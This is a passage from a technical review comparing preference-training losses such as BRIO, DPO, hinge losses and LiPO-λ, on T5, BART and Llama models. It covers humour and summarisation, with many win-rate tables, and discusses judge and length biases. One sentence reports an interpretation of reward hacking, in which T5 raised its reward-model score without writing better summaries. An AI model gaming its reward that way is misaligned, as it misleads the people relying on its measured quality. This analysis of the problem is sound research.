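They used the direct choice for both training and evaluation. It agreed with people on humour in about three-quarters of cases. If the same rate holds for the training pairs, people would reverse the winner and loser in roughly a quarter of them. Agreement was lower on whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning. Asking Llama 2 only about meaning raised agreement to 65%, but combining separate judgements of humour and meaning made the choice depend much more on the order of presentation.

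The appendix also has human ratings of three students against the teacher, Llama 2. People found the imitation model's paraphrases at least as funny as Llama 2's in 23% of cases, BRIO's in 43% and DPO's in 51%. For preserving meaning, the rates were 38%, 32% and 34%, so the extra humour may have slightly reduced accuracy. There are no human ratings for the combined model.

With 100 sentences, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 7 points. The human ratings therefore confirm that feedback made BART funnier, but they can't settle whether DPO is better than BRIO. They are more informative next to the two automatic judges, using the overall rates on EmpatheticDialogues:

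| Model | People | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| BRIO | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| DPO | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| BRIO, then DPO | – | 56 | 65 |

All three judges give the imitation model nearly the same score. Llama 2 scores the models trained on its choices higher than the other two judges do. Its scores exceed GPT-4's by 5 points for BRIO, 8 for DPO and 9 for the combined model, as would be expected if BART had partly learned Llama 2's particular preferences. GPT-4's scores stay within 3 points of the human ones, so its estimate that DPO leads BRIO by about 4 points looks more trustworthy than Llama 2's estimate of 7.

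The same thing happened when Liu, Shi and colleagues used BRIO and GPT rankings to train BART to summarise. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of two BRIO models, one of them trained on GPT-4's rankings, to its own. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those of the model trained on GPT-4's rankings.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related bias by training small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 and having the same large models judge the results. Judges often favoured the student trained on their own text, and the bias was strongest for the smallest students and for subjective questions. BART is smaller than any student they tested, and humour is highly subjective. Yet although all five BART models had imitated Llama 2, Llama 2's score for the imitation model is no higher than GPT-4's. The inflated scores in this experiment therefore seem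 to come from training on the critic's choices, not from copying its style.

GPT-4 isn't a neutral judge of humour either. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) examined ratings of answers in oogiri, a Japanese game of improvising funny replies to a prompt. Language models' ratings of human-written answers correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The models also rated answers by other language models about as highly as the best human answers, while people rated those answers below the middle group of human ones. That bias should matter less in Ravi and colleagues' comparisons, because a language model wrote both paraphrases in each.

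### Longer paraphrases

In 20% of all pairs, people preferred the shorter paraphrase but Llama 2 chose the longer one. Training on Llama 2's choices can therefore make BART write longer paraphrases. Without countermeasures, these could grow to almost twice the length of the input. Ravi and colleagues report that the effect was stronger with longer training and with BRIO, so they filtered out pairs of unequal length.

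The filter limits the problem but doesn't remove it. At a ratio of 0.8, the longer paraphrase has 25% more tokens than the shorter one, and the critic can still favour it. The paper doesn't give average output lengths for the five models, so readers can't check how much of each score is due to length.

This weakness probably strengthens the evidence for DPO over BRIO. If BRIO made the paraphrases longer and Llama 2 was biased towards longer ones, BRIO should have had an unfair advantage, yet DPO still scored higher. The combined model's result is more suspect, because length grew most with longer training and with BRIO, and this model trained for twice as long and spent half of that time on BRIO.

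### New pairs during training

In the main experiment, the critic judged BART's paraphrases once and BART trained on the same pairs for all 10 epochs. Ravi and colleagues also tried stopping during BRIO training to let the improved BART write new paraphrases for the critic. They did this halfway through, for two rounds of feedback in total, or at every epoch, for ten rounds. To see how this compares with having more examples, they varied the number of teacher paraphrases too:

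| Teacher paraphrases | Imitation | BRIO, one round | BRIO, two rounds | BRIO, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 24 | 43 | 56 | 66 |
| 24,000 | 26 | 45 | – | – |
| 36,000 | 30 | 53 | – | – |

All these rates come from Llama 2. With 12,000 paraphrases of 4,000 sentences, one round of feedback scored 13 points higher than imitation of the full dataset. Ten rounds raised the score by another 23 points, to 66, one point above the combined model, which had three times as many teacher paraphrases and twice as many epochs of preference training.

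More rounds also require more judgements by the critic. If each sentence supplies one pair, ten rounds on 4,000 sentences produce up to 40,000 pairs, compared with 12,000 for one round on the full set. But two rounds produce only about 8,000 pairs, and they scored 56, compared with 53 for the full set. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, so two rounds on a third of the sentences did about as well or better with fewer judgements. Newer pairs seem to help more than additional old ones, probably because they contain the mistakes BART still makes.

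The gain from new pairs is about three times DPO's lead over BRIO under the same judge. If Llama 2's scores are reliable, an engineer with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on generating and judging new outputs than on choosing between the losses. But the scores may be less reliable here than anywhere else in the study, because BART can learn Llama 2's biases over the ten rounds, including its bias toward longer outputs. Ravi and colleagues don't report GPT-4 or human scores for this model.

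They also trained a DPO model with two rounds of feedback, but show only one of its paraphrases. The original sentence was about a couple buying their first brand new car. The one-round model produced a joke about replacing a rusty old clunker, and the two-round model produced one about upgrading from "legs" to "wheels". Without a win rate for the two-round model, we can't tell whether DPO gains as much from new pairs as BRIO does.

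### No replication so far

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the comparison, on humour or any other task. Papers that cite the original study tend to do so for its distillation. In *daDPO*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list it among methods that train a small model using only a large model's text, and then develop a version of DPO that also uses the large model's probabilities. Their students are decoder-only chat models, and they do not test BRIO.

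The closest later experiment is on humour but leaves out BRIO and encoder-decoder models. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters to write jokes, mostly about news headlines. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts while playing six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist, and Llama 3.3 ranked the jokes. Ajayi and Mitra trained the small model to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt. They then trained a copy of it with DPO on 6,000 pairs, each containing one of the five best jokes and one of the five worst.

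DPO made no measurable difference. When Llama 3.3 judged the models' jokes on 400 new prompts, the imitation model scored 1128 and the DPO model 1124 on a chess-style rating scale. With that gap, the higher-rated model should win about 50.6% of the time. A second judge, Qwen 2.5, put DPO ahead by 6 points, again within the margin of error.

Ravi and colleagues had found a gain of 22 to 32 points from DPO over imitation, but their baseline was different. Their BART model had imitated all of Llama 2's paraphrases, good and bad, while Ajayi and Mitra had already used the critic's ranking to choose what their model should imitate. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the examples are good enough. But DPO also beat a BART model trained only on the critic's winners, by 17 to 24 points. It may matter more that BART trained on pairs of its own outputs, while the 7-billion-parameter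 model trained on pairs written by others and so couldn't learn from them what was wrong with its own jokes.

*HumorGen* also gives a reason to be careful with the 76% agreement between Llama 2 and people. Three human judges compared 60 pairs of jokes by good models and all agreed on only 31.7% of them. The language model's choice matched the human consensus on 58.3%. Jokes are harder to compare when they are similar in quality, as they are when one comes from BART trained with BRIO and the other from BART trained with DPO.

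## Controlled comparisons of ranking and logistic losses on encoder-decoder models

Ravi and colleagues' experiment can't explain DPO's small lead over BRIO on humorous paraphrases, because the two losses differ in several ways at once. Between 2022 and 2024, Google researchers ran experiments that vary these features more or less separately, with the same starting model and data. None of them uses BRIO's complete loss, but they cover most of its differences from DPO:

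| Difference between DPO and BRIO | Experiments that vary it |
|---|---|
| Reference model in the score | A hinge loss with and without a reference model, on T5 |
| Logistic or hinge penalty | DPO against a hinge on the same scores, on T5 |
| One pair or a ranked list | A pairwise hinge against BRIO's growing margins, on PEGASUS; several list losses, on T5 |
| Cross-entropy term | Hinge losses with and without it, on PEGASUS and T5 |
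| Length normalisation in the loss | None |

### The shape of the margin

The earliest of these experiments comes closest to BRIO. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* starts from a 500-million-parameter PEGASUS model after cross-entropy training. The model generates candidates, a critic orders them by similarity to the reference text, and training continues with one of four losses:

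- The pairwise loss takes one random pair of candidates and applies a hinge with a fixed margin.
- The proportional loss does the same, but its margin grows with the difference in similarity.
- The list-wise loss is BRIO's ranking loss without length normalisation.
- The expected-reward loss has no margin. It raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

The table gives ROUGE-1 on four summarisation datasets, and the last column gives the average relative gain in a score that combines three versions of ROUGE.

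| Loss | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Pairwise, fixed margin | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 | 4.27% |
| Pairwise, proportional margin | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 | 3.63% |
| List-wise, as in BRIO | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 | 3.47% |

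Even the weakest loss achieved 81% of the strongest loss's gain. BRIO's list-wise form showed no visible benefit over a single random pair, although it makes many more comparisons per article. The paper gives no error bars, so the order of the four losses could easily change in a second run. Sun and colleagues found that a proportional margin slightly improved BRIO, but here it did slightly worse than a fixed one, so the exact margin probably matters little.

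The researchers also compared ways of keeping the model's output fluent. Cross-entropy on the reference text gave a gain of 4.06%, a KL penalty 4.09%, and no such term 3.48%. The gain without such a term is surprising, because BRIO-Ctr, which used only the ranking loss, could no longer write usable summaries. The two experiments differ in model, candidates, score scale and number of comparisons, so it is hard to say which difference kept PEGASUS fluent.

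Length normalisation was used only during decoding. Before ranking training, removing it from beam search lowered the combined score by 5.15%. After training, the gain over the original model was 3.42% with normalisation and 3.31% without it. Training on plain sums therefore removed most of the need for length correction, but the comparison did not test a loss that used length-normalised scores.

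The same paper compares a 2-billion-parameter PEGASUS model with BRIO's published results. Training with the pairwise ranking loss raised the model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.31 to 47.97, about the same gain as BRIO had given BART. On XSum, the model gained only 0.20 points, compared with 1.61 for BRIO, but from a baseline two points higher. These figures are not a controlled test of the losses because the models differ in size and pretraining, and the researchers increased the beam width from 5 to 10 after ranking training.

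### Human pairs and the model's own outputs

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) replaced similarity to a reference text with human preferences. It used the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters, along with 64,000 human choices between summaries by various models. The generator was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, trained with a pairwise hinge loss plus cross-entropy.

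They trained on two kinds of pairs. The first were the human-labelled pairs themselves, whose summaries came from other models. For the second, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on the human choices to act as a ranking model. T5-large then wrote eight summaries per post, and the ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, which yielded seven pairs. The same ranking model measured how often the finished generator beat the reference text:

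| Training after the first cross-entropy stage | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Cross-entropy on winners of the human pairs | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Cross-entropy on the best of eight own summaries | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| Hinge on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| Hinge on own summaries, cross-entropy on reference texts | 38.0 | 86.2% |
| Hinge on own summaries, cross-entropy on the best own summary | 37.5 | 85.5% |

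As in the humour experiment, comparing winners with losers helped far more than imitating the winners. The target of the cross-entropy term made almost no difference, so BRIO probably does not need reference texts for this term. This is useful for tasks that have a critic but no good references.

The 3-point gap between human pairs and the model's own summaries does not capture how much less stable training was with human pairs. With human pairs, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. The 82.9% comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected. With its own summaries, T5 converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human pairs caused the instability because they contain outputs unlike anything T5 would write.

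The researchers used the ranking model for both training and evaluation, so they also asked people to compare four summaries for each of 100 posts. People chose the hinge-trained model's summary as best in 73% of cases, the reference text in 13%, and the summary from the model trained to imitate its own best summaries in 5%. In a separate comparison, the hinge-trained model beat a 6-billion-parameter decoder-only model trained with PPO in 66% of cases. But its summaries were about four words longer on average, and the two models did about equally well after controlling for length.

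### Three losses and three sources of pairs

In the most informative experiment of the series, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained T5-large with every combination of three losses and three sources of preference pairs. The losses were SLiC's hinge loss without cross-entropy, the same hinge loss with a reference model in the score, and DPO. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the reference model, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the penalty's shape.

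The first source was existing human pairs. The second was T5's own outputs, sampled from the starting model and labelled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. The third was meant to resemble samples from the ideal model $P^*$. For each source text, T5 wrote 64 outputs, and a program accepted each with probability

$$e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the output's reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest reward among the outputs not yet accepted. With β at 0.5, an output whose reward is 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance. The program stopped at eight outputs, which made four pairs.

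The tests covered Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, in which the model writes a helpful reply to a user. The win rates below are percentages, measured against the reference text, which for dialogue is the reply that human raters preferred. The first judge is the ranking model that also labelled the sampled pairs, the second is a different reward model trained on the same human choices, and the third is PaLM 2-L, a large language model that was not used in training.

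Reddit summaries:

| Source of pairs | Loss | Ranking model | Second reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | Plain hinge | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 |
| Human pairs | Reference-relative hinge | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 |
| Human pairs | DPO | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 |
| Starting model | Plain hinge | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 |
| Starting model | Reference-relative hinge | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 |
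| Starting model | DPO | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 |
| Near the ideal model | Plain hinge | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 |
| Near the ideal model | Reference-relative hinge | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 |
| Near the ideal model | DPO | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 |

Dialogue:

| Source of pairs | Loss | Ranking model | Second reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | Plain hinge | 35.95 | 27.56 | 15.69 |
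| Human pairs | Reference-relative hinge | 49.55 | 37.23 | 22.89 |
| Human pairs | DPO | 51.63 | 36.13 | 24.01 |
| Starting model | Plain hinge | 80.82 | 54.55 | 30.66 |
| Starting model | Reference-relative hinge | 82.40 | 56.55 | 35.96 |
| Starting model | DPO | 85.09 | 58.65 | 39.56 |
| Near the ideal model | Plain hinge | 82.21 | 55.22 | 32.56 |
| Near the ideal model | Reference-relative hinge | 84.44 | 57.75 | 38.58 |
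| Near the ideal model | DPO | 86.94 | 59.15 | 40.98 |

The source of the pairs mattered more than the loss. On dialogue, replacing human pairs with samples from the starting model raised the ranking model's win rate by 33 to 45 points. Switching the loss on the same pairs changed the win rate by at most 16 points, and by less than 5 when the pairs came from T5. Even cross-entropy training on T5's best sampled reply reached 24.99% with the language model as judge, slightly above DPO on human pairs.

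Most of this effect comes from using T5's own outputs. Moving from the starting model's samples to samples closer to the ideal model's added only about 2 points on dialogue, less than the gap between the plain hinge loss and DPO. Switching to T5's outputs also changes the source of the preference labels, since a ranking model replaces individual human choices. The ranking model matched human choices in only about 70% of held-out dialogue pairs, but it labels pairs more consistently than a mixed group of raters would.

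DPO scored highest of the losses in all six comparisons judged by the language model. Adding a reference model to the hinge gained 4.6 points on average, and replacing the hinge with the logistic penalty gained another 1.6. The second gain is close to the noise on Reddit. Two of the paper's tables appear to report the same DPO model, with the same score from the ranking model, but one gives it 69.02 and the other 68.51.

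On Reddit, the two reward models ranked the plain hinge first for every source, and the language model ranked it last. Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that T5 had learned to raise its reward model score without writing better summaries. The result may not apply to BRIO, because the plain hinge here had a margin of 20 in log-probability, compared with 1 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment and a similarly small one in BRIO.

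They had dropped SLiC's cross-entropy term after a separate test on Reddit summaries. With the term weighted at 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, the ranking model's win rate stayed between 90.1% and 90.8%, and the language model's between 67.3% and 67.8%. For each run in the main experiment, they kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate. If they did the same here, a model whose writing deteriorated late in training would still have received a good score. The term therefore looks unnecessary when engineers can stop training at the right moment, but may still be a useful safeguard otherwise.

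Human raters compared the three sources of pairs, with the loss held fixed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they chose each model's output as the best:

| Source of pairs | Reddit, DPO | Reddit, reference-relative hinge | Dialogue, DPO | Dialogue, reference-relative hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 21 | 21 | 15 | 13 |
| Starting model | 10 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| Near the ideal model | 48 | 46 | 31 | 33 |

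The pattern is almost identical for the two losses, although raters never compared them directly. Raters disagreed with all three automatic judges about the Reddit summaries, preferring the model trained on human pairs to the one trained on the starting model's samples by about two to one. A model's own outputs are therefore not necessarily better training material, at least when T5 already summarises well and its samples are very similar.

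Model size also affects the results. With DPO and an 11-billion-parameter T5, moving from human pairs to samples near the ideal model raised the language model's win rate only from 85.0% to 86.0% on Reddit, but from 52.8% to 70.3% on dialogue.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also adapted their Reddit summariser to CNN/DailyMail without training on any of that dataset's reference texts. With samples near the ideal model, the plain hinge scored 35.5% in the language model's evaluation, DPO 39.7% and the reference-relative hinge 42.2%. The reference model helped again, but this time the hinge beat DPO's logistic penalty, whose small advantage evidently does not hold on every task.

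### Ranked lists of eight

BRIO trains on every pair from a ranked list. Liu, Qin and colleagues tested this with T5-large, sampling eight outputs per source text and using the 11-billion-parameter ranking model to score them. Every loss in their comparison has DPO's reference-relative score. The pairwise losses train on all pairs from the list and give each the same weight. The win rates below are again against the reference text, with 95% intervals:

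| Loss | Reddit, ranking model | Reddit, language model | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 87.23 ± 0.78 | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 89.68 ± 0.72 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 88.52 ± 0.74 | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 91.11 ± 0.66 | 44.80 ± 1.00 |
| List version of DPO | 88.27 ± 0.76 | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 90.61 ± 0.72 | 43.25 ± 1.02 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 ± 0.65 | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 92.60 ± 0.62 | 47.90 ± 0.98 |

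The logistic penalty beat the hinge by 1.3 points on Reddit and 1.4 on dialogue when evaluated with the ranking model. If the models' results are independent, the 95% intervals for these differences run from 0.2 to 2.4 and from 0.5 to 2.4. When evaluated with the language model, the penalties showed no difference on Reddit, but the logistic penalty was 2.7 points ahead on dialogue. As with the humour results, the intervals don't include variation between training runs, which could be as large as these differences.

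LiPO-λ, which gives pairs different weights, did better than either. The weight of a pair $i, j$ is

$$\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where ψ is an output's quality score between 0 and 1, and τ is its current place when the program sorts the list by DPO's implicit reward. For the same gap in quality, a pair in first and second place gets about 21 times as much weight as a pair in seventh and eighth. BRIO requires the same margin in both cases, so it works as hard on the order of the two worst candidates as on the order of the two best. That effort is mostly wasted if the aim is to write one good output.

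LiPO-λ did worse when the researchers held either factor constant. It was the only method that kept improving as the lists grew longer, although most others gained something from having more than two outputs. Losses for matching each output's quality score separately did worst, reaching only 49% and 64% on Reddit with the ranking model as judge. This suggests that comparing outputs matters more than choosing between a hinge and a logistic curve.

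Human raters preferred the weighted loss, LiPO-λ, choosing its output in 40% of Reddit cases, against 19% for ordinary DPO and 16% for the list version. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%, with ties making up the rest. The advantage was smaller with an 11-billion-parameter T5, where raters chose LiPO-λ in 27% of Reddit cases and DPO in 25%. The gap between the two on dialogue, as judged by the language model, also fell from 3.1 points to 1.0. Neither the human ratings nor the runs with the larger model included a hinge loss.

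The ranking model supplied the quality scores in all these runs. On a smaller dataset with only human rankings, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference text and DPO won 25.5%. But the test set had 155 prompts, so the gap is only two or three prompts.

### The same question on decoder-only models

In each T5 comparison, the researchers used the same scale for every loss, so a loss that needs a different scale would look worse than it is. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, addressed this problem on decoder-only models by tuning each of eight losses, trying at least six values of β and usually several learning rates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare its outputs with reference summaries for 500 posts.

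DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and SimPO 91.6%. Seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and with 500 posts, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points. Like BRIO, SimPO has no reference model and uses length-normalised scores, so this near-tie is the best available evidence that those two features matter little once both methods are well tuned. But it is weak evidence because SimPO keeps the logistic penalty and the experiment didn't include BRIO or any other hinge loss. Almost any reasonable method may also do well on this task, which would hide real differences.

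Tuning mattered far more than the choice among these seven losses. Adjusting β improved the win rate by 43.4 points for ASFT, which raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's separately, and by 7.0 points for ORPO, which compares the two outputs through their odds. A 4-point lead for DPO over BRIO in an experiment that doesn't report its settings is smaller than either gain.

On harder tasks, in which Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to follow general instructions, losses that depend on the difference between the winner's and loser's scores usually beat those that treat the two outputs separately. They suggest that the latter waste capacity on raising or lowering all of a prompt's output scores together, which doesn't change their order. DPO and BRIO's ranking loss both depend on the difference, so this finding gives no reason to prefer one to the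 other.

ORPO normally includes a cross-entropy term on the winner. In their experiments, starting from a model already trained with cross-entropy, ORPO scored 13.4% on a standard chat benchmark with this term and 24.1% without it. This looks unfavourable to BRIO, which also uses cross-entropy, but BRIO differs in two ways. Its ranking term worked best with a weight of 100, compared with at most 1 in these runs, so cross-entropy has much less influence. It also applies cross-entropy to the reference text instead of the winner. The T5 experiments, in which cross-entropy neither helped nor hurt much, are a better guide for encoder-decoder models.

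The reference model may be more useful when the starting model is weak. After first-stage training on 1% to 5% of the instruction data, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, generally did better than the other losses. With 10% of the data or more, all the methods came close to their best results. An engineer with few reference texts might therefore have reason to choose DPO, although nobody has tested this on BART or T5.

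### Which pairs to label

The experiments with T5 changed where the outputs came from. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, keep the outputs fixed and ask which pairs a human should judge when labels are expensive. For DPO, they prove that with $n$ labelled pairs, under certain assumptions, the trained model falls short of the ideal one by at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\bigl(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

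Here $C$ is a constant, $\Sigma$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction of change in the model's parameters, $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, and $I$ measures how strongly each change affects the model's output. The trace, tr, adds up the remaining uncertainty over all directions. A good selection of pairs therefore covers the directions that affect the output most. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other training method could fully make up for badly chosen pairs.

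In simulations, choosing pairs by how probable their outputs were under the starting model did worse than choosing them uniformly at random. A model's own outputs are still a good pool to draw pairs from, but the most typical pairs in it may teach the model little.

Han and colleagues then tested their selection rule on real text. GPT-2 Large wrote eight continuations for each of 175 film-review openings, and they used the rule to pick one pair per opening. DPO training on these pairs gave a better balance of positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model than training on arbitrary pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 existing pairs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, this model's replies beat the dataset's preferred replies more often than did those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

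Both models are decoder-only, but the theory, like DPO's derivation, doesn't depend on the architecture, so the selection rule should also apply to T5 or BART. An earlier result from Liu, Zhao and colleagues supports this. They trained T5-large with DPO on 63 pairs per post from a full tournament among 64 of its samples, and it had a win rate of 71.1% as judged by the language model. Training on four pairs from eight samples near the ideal model gave 71.9%. However, the smaller set didn't reduce the amount of scoring, because the ranking model had to score all 64 samples to choose the eight.

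Selecting pairs is therefore most useful when human raters or a large language model provide the labels. It happens before training, whichever loss the model is trained with.

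## Whether a second objective adds anything

In the humour experiment, BART trained with BRIO and then DPO scored 4 to 5 points higher on the main test set than BART trained with DPO alone, but it also trained for longer and on extra pairs. Such a gain is easier to judge if we know what a second stage would do without new information.

### Two stages with the same reward

Suppose an engineer runs DPO twice on pairs that reflect the same reward $r$, and uses the result of the first run as the reference model for the second. With strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the ideal results are

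$$P_1 \propto P_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta_1}, \qquad P_2 \propto P_1\, e^{r/\beta_2} = P_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta_1}\, e^{r/\beta_2}.$$

The exponents add up, so $P_2$ is also the ideal result of a single run with

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}.$$

Two runs with β at 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one run with β at 0.05. In the earlier example of three summaries, one run with β at 1 raises the good summary from 10% to 34%. A second run raises it to 66%, as one run with β at 0.5 would.

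A second training stage with the same signal mainly lets the model move further from the starting model, which an engineer can achieve with less compute by lowering β. To beat a well-tuned single run, the second stage must add new preference pairs, use a different signal or make the same optimum easier to reach.

If the stages have different rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, the exponent becomes $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$. One run on this weighted sum would have the same ideal result, and so would the two stages in reverse order. Any effect of order must therefore come from real training falling short of the ideal.

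BRIO has no formula for an ideal model, so it has no β to put into the equation, but part of the argument still applies when DPO comes second. If BRIO produces a model $P_B$, the ideal result of DPO is proportional to $P_B\, e^{r/\beta}$, whatever $P_B$ looks like. When both stages rely on the same critic, BRIO has already raised the probability of many of the outputs that DPO raises again, and the final model is probably further from the original than DPO alone would make it. DPO with a lower β is therefore a fairer baseline for the combination than DPO with the same β.

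### Why the order matters

When DPO follows BRIO, the BRIO model normally becomes the reference model. Ravi and colleagues describe DPO's reference model as an exact frozen copy of the model, so they presumably did this too. Every pair then starts with a margin of zero and half the maximum weight, even if BRIO already ranks it correctly.

For example, suppose BRIO has turned a winner's deficit of 5 points of log-probability into a lead of 10. With the BRIO-trained model as the reference and β at 0.1, DPO's implied probability of the recorded choice reaches 90% only when the lead is 32. If the engineer uses the model from before BRIO as the reference, the winner's 15-point gain counts towards DPO's margin, so the pair starts with a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.18. Pairs that BRIO has not yet improved then have more influence on DPO's updates.

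When BRIO training follows DPO, it uses no reference model, so only the starting weights and the cross-entropy term limit how far the model changes. The ranking loss ignores pairs in which the winner already leads by the required margin and corrects the others. There may be many to correct, because DPO often leaves the loser with the higher average log-probability. This order could suit a summariser that uses beam search, because the last stage trains the scores that beam search compares. However, the cross-entropy term could pull the model back towards the reference texts and undo some of the effect of DPO. No study appears to have tested this order.

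### Sequential training on decoder-only models

The humour experiment seems to be the only study that trained an encoder-decoder model with two preference losses in sequence. Several studies have trained decoder-only models in stages, though most change the data between stages rather than the loss.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one goal and then on another, in both orders, resetting the reference model in between. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the winner had gained on the loser since the original model, so 50% means no change:

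| Data | First goal | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Second goal | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | Harmless | 67.0 | 61.4 | Helpful | 57.8 |
| Anthropic dialogues | Helpful | 66.1 | 55.4 | Harmless | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | Coherence | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | Verbosity | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 95.6 | 95.9 | Helpful | 58.7 |

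The order of the objectives clearly mattered, though ideally it would not. On Anthropic's dialogues, training on harmlessness first gave better final results on both goals. On HelpSteer2, results for each goal were better when it was trained last. The second stage usually erased part of what the model had learned in the first, but a strong safety signal remained intact. BRIO and DPO have the same goal when they use the same critic, so the second stage should erase less. For goals that differ, *SPO* (2024) adds the implicit reward from the first stage to the second-stage loss, which discourages updates that undo what the model has learned.

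Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether a second stage helps when the total data stay the same. In *sDPO* (2024), they trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on about 72,000 pairs, either all at once or in two DPO stages with the reference model moved forward in between. The scores are averages over four question-answering benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 69.51 |
| One stage | 72.67 |
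| Two stages, easier dataset first | 74.31 |
| Two stages, random split | 72.56 |

Two stages did no better than one when the data was split at random. They helped only when the easier pairs came first, so the gain seems to have come from the order of the data. Most of the gain was on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA.

In *Pre-DPO* (2025), Pan, Shen and colleagues found a larger benefit from a second run that uses the first one differently. They train a model with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the starting model and train it with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. Pairs then start with different weights. With β at 0.1, a pair on which the first run gained 10 points of log-probability starts with a weight of 0.73, and one on which it lost 10 starts with 0.27. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model was able to learn in the first.

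They also compared this with two epochs of ordinary DPO, which take the same amount of computing. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, corrected for length:

| Model | DPO, one epoch | DPO, two epochs | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 35.2 | 39.3 |

Longer training does not explain these gains, and a looser tie to the starting model can explain little of the base model's gain. The base model's best β was 0.005 in the first run and 0.05 in the second. By the formula above, this is equivalent to a single run at 0.0045, only slightly below the first run's value. Easier optimisation is a better explanation. The benefit was uneven when Pan and colleagues trained another model on each half of a dataset, with Pre-DPO gaining 2.3 points over DPO on one half and 0.2 on the other.

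The version that starts with SimPO is the closest parallel to BRIO followed by DPO, because SimPO also uses length-normalised scores and no reference model. This version improved on SimPO by 1.2 to 5.0 points across all four models tested, but the paper reports no SimPO training run of equal length. It also isn't strictly stacking, because the second run uses the SimPO-trained model only as a reference and doesn't continue training it. An engineer could use a BRIO-trained model in the same way, but this is untested.

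Nvidia trained its largest Nemotron-4 model using DPO with a small cross-entropy term, followed by three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). RPO keeps DPO's implicit reward but trains the gap in that reward between the preferred and rejected responses to match the gap in a reward model's scores. This avoids sharply lowering the probability of a rejected response that is nearly as good as the preferred one.

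| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (MT-Bench) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

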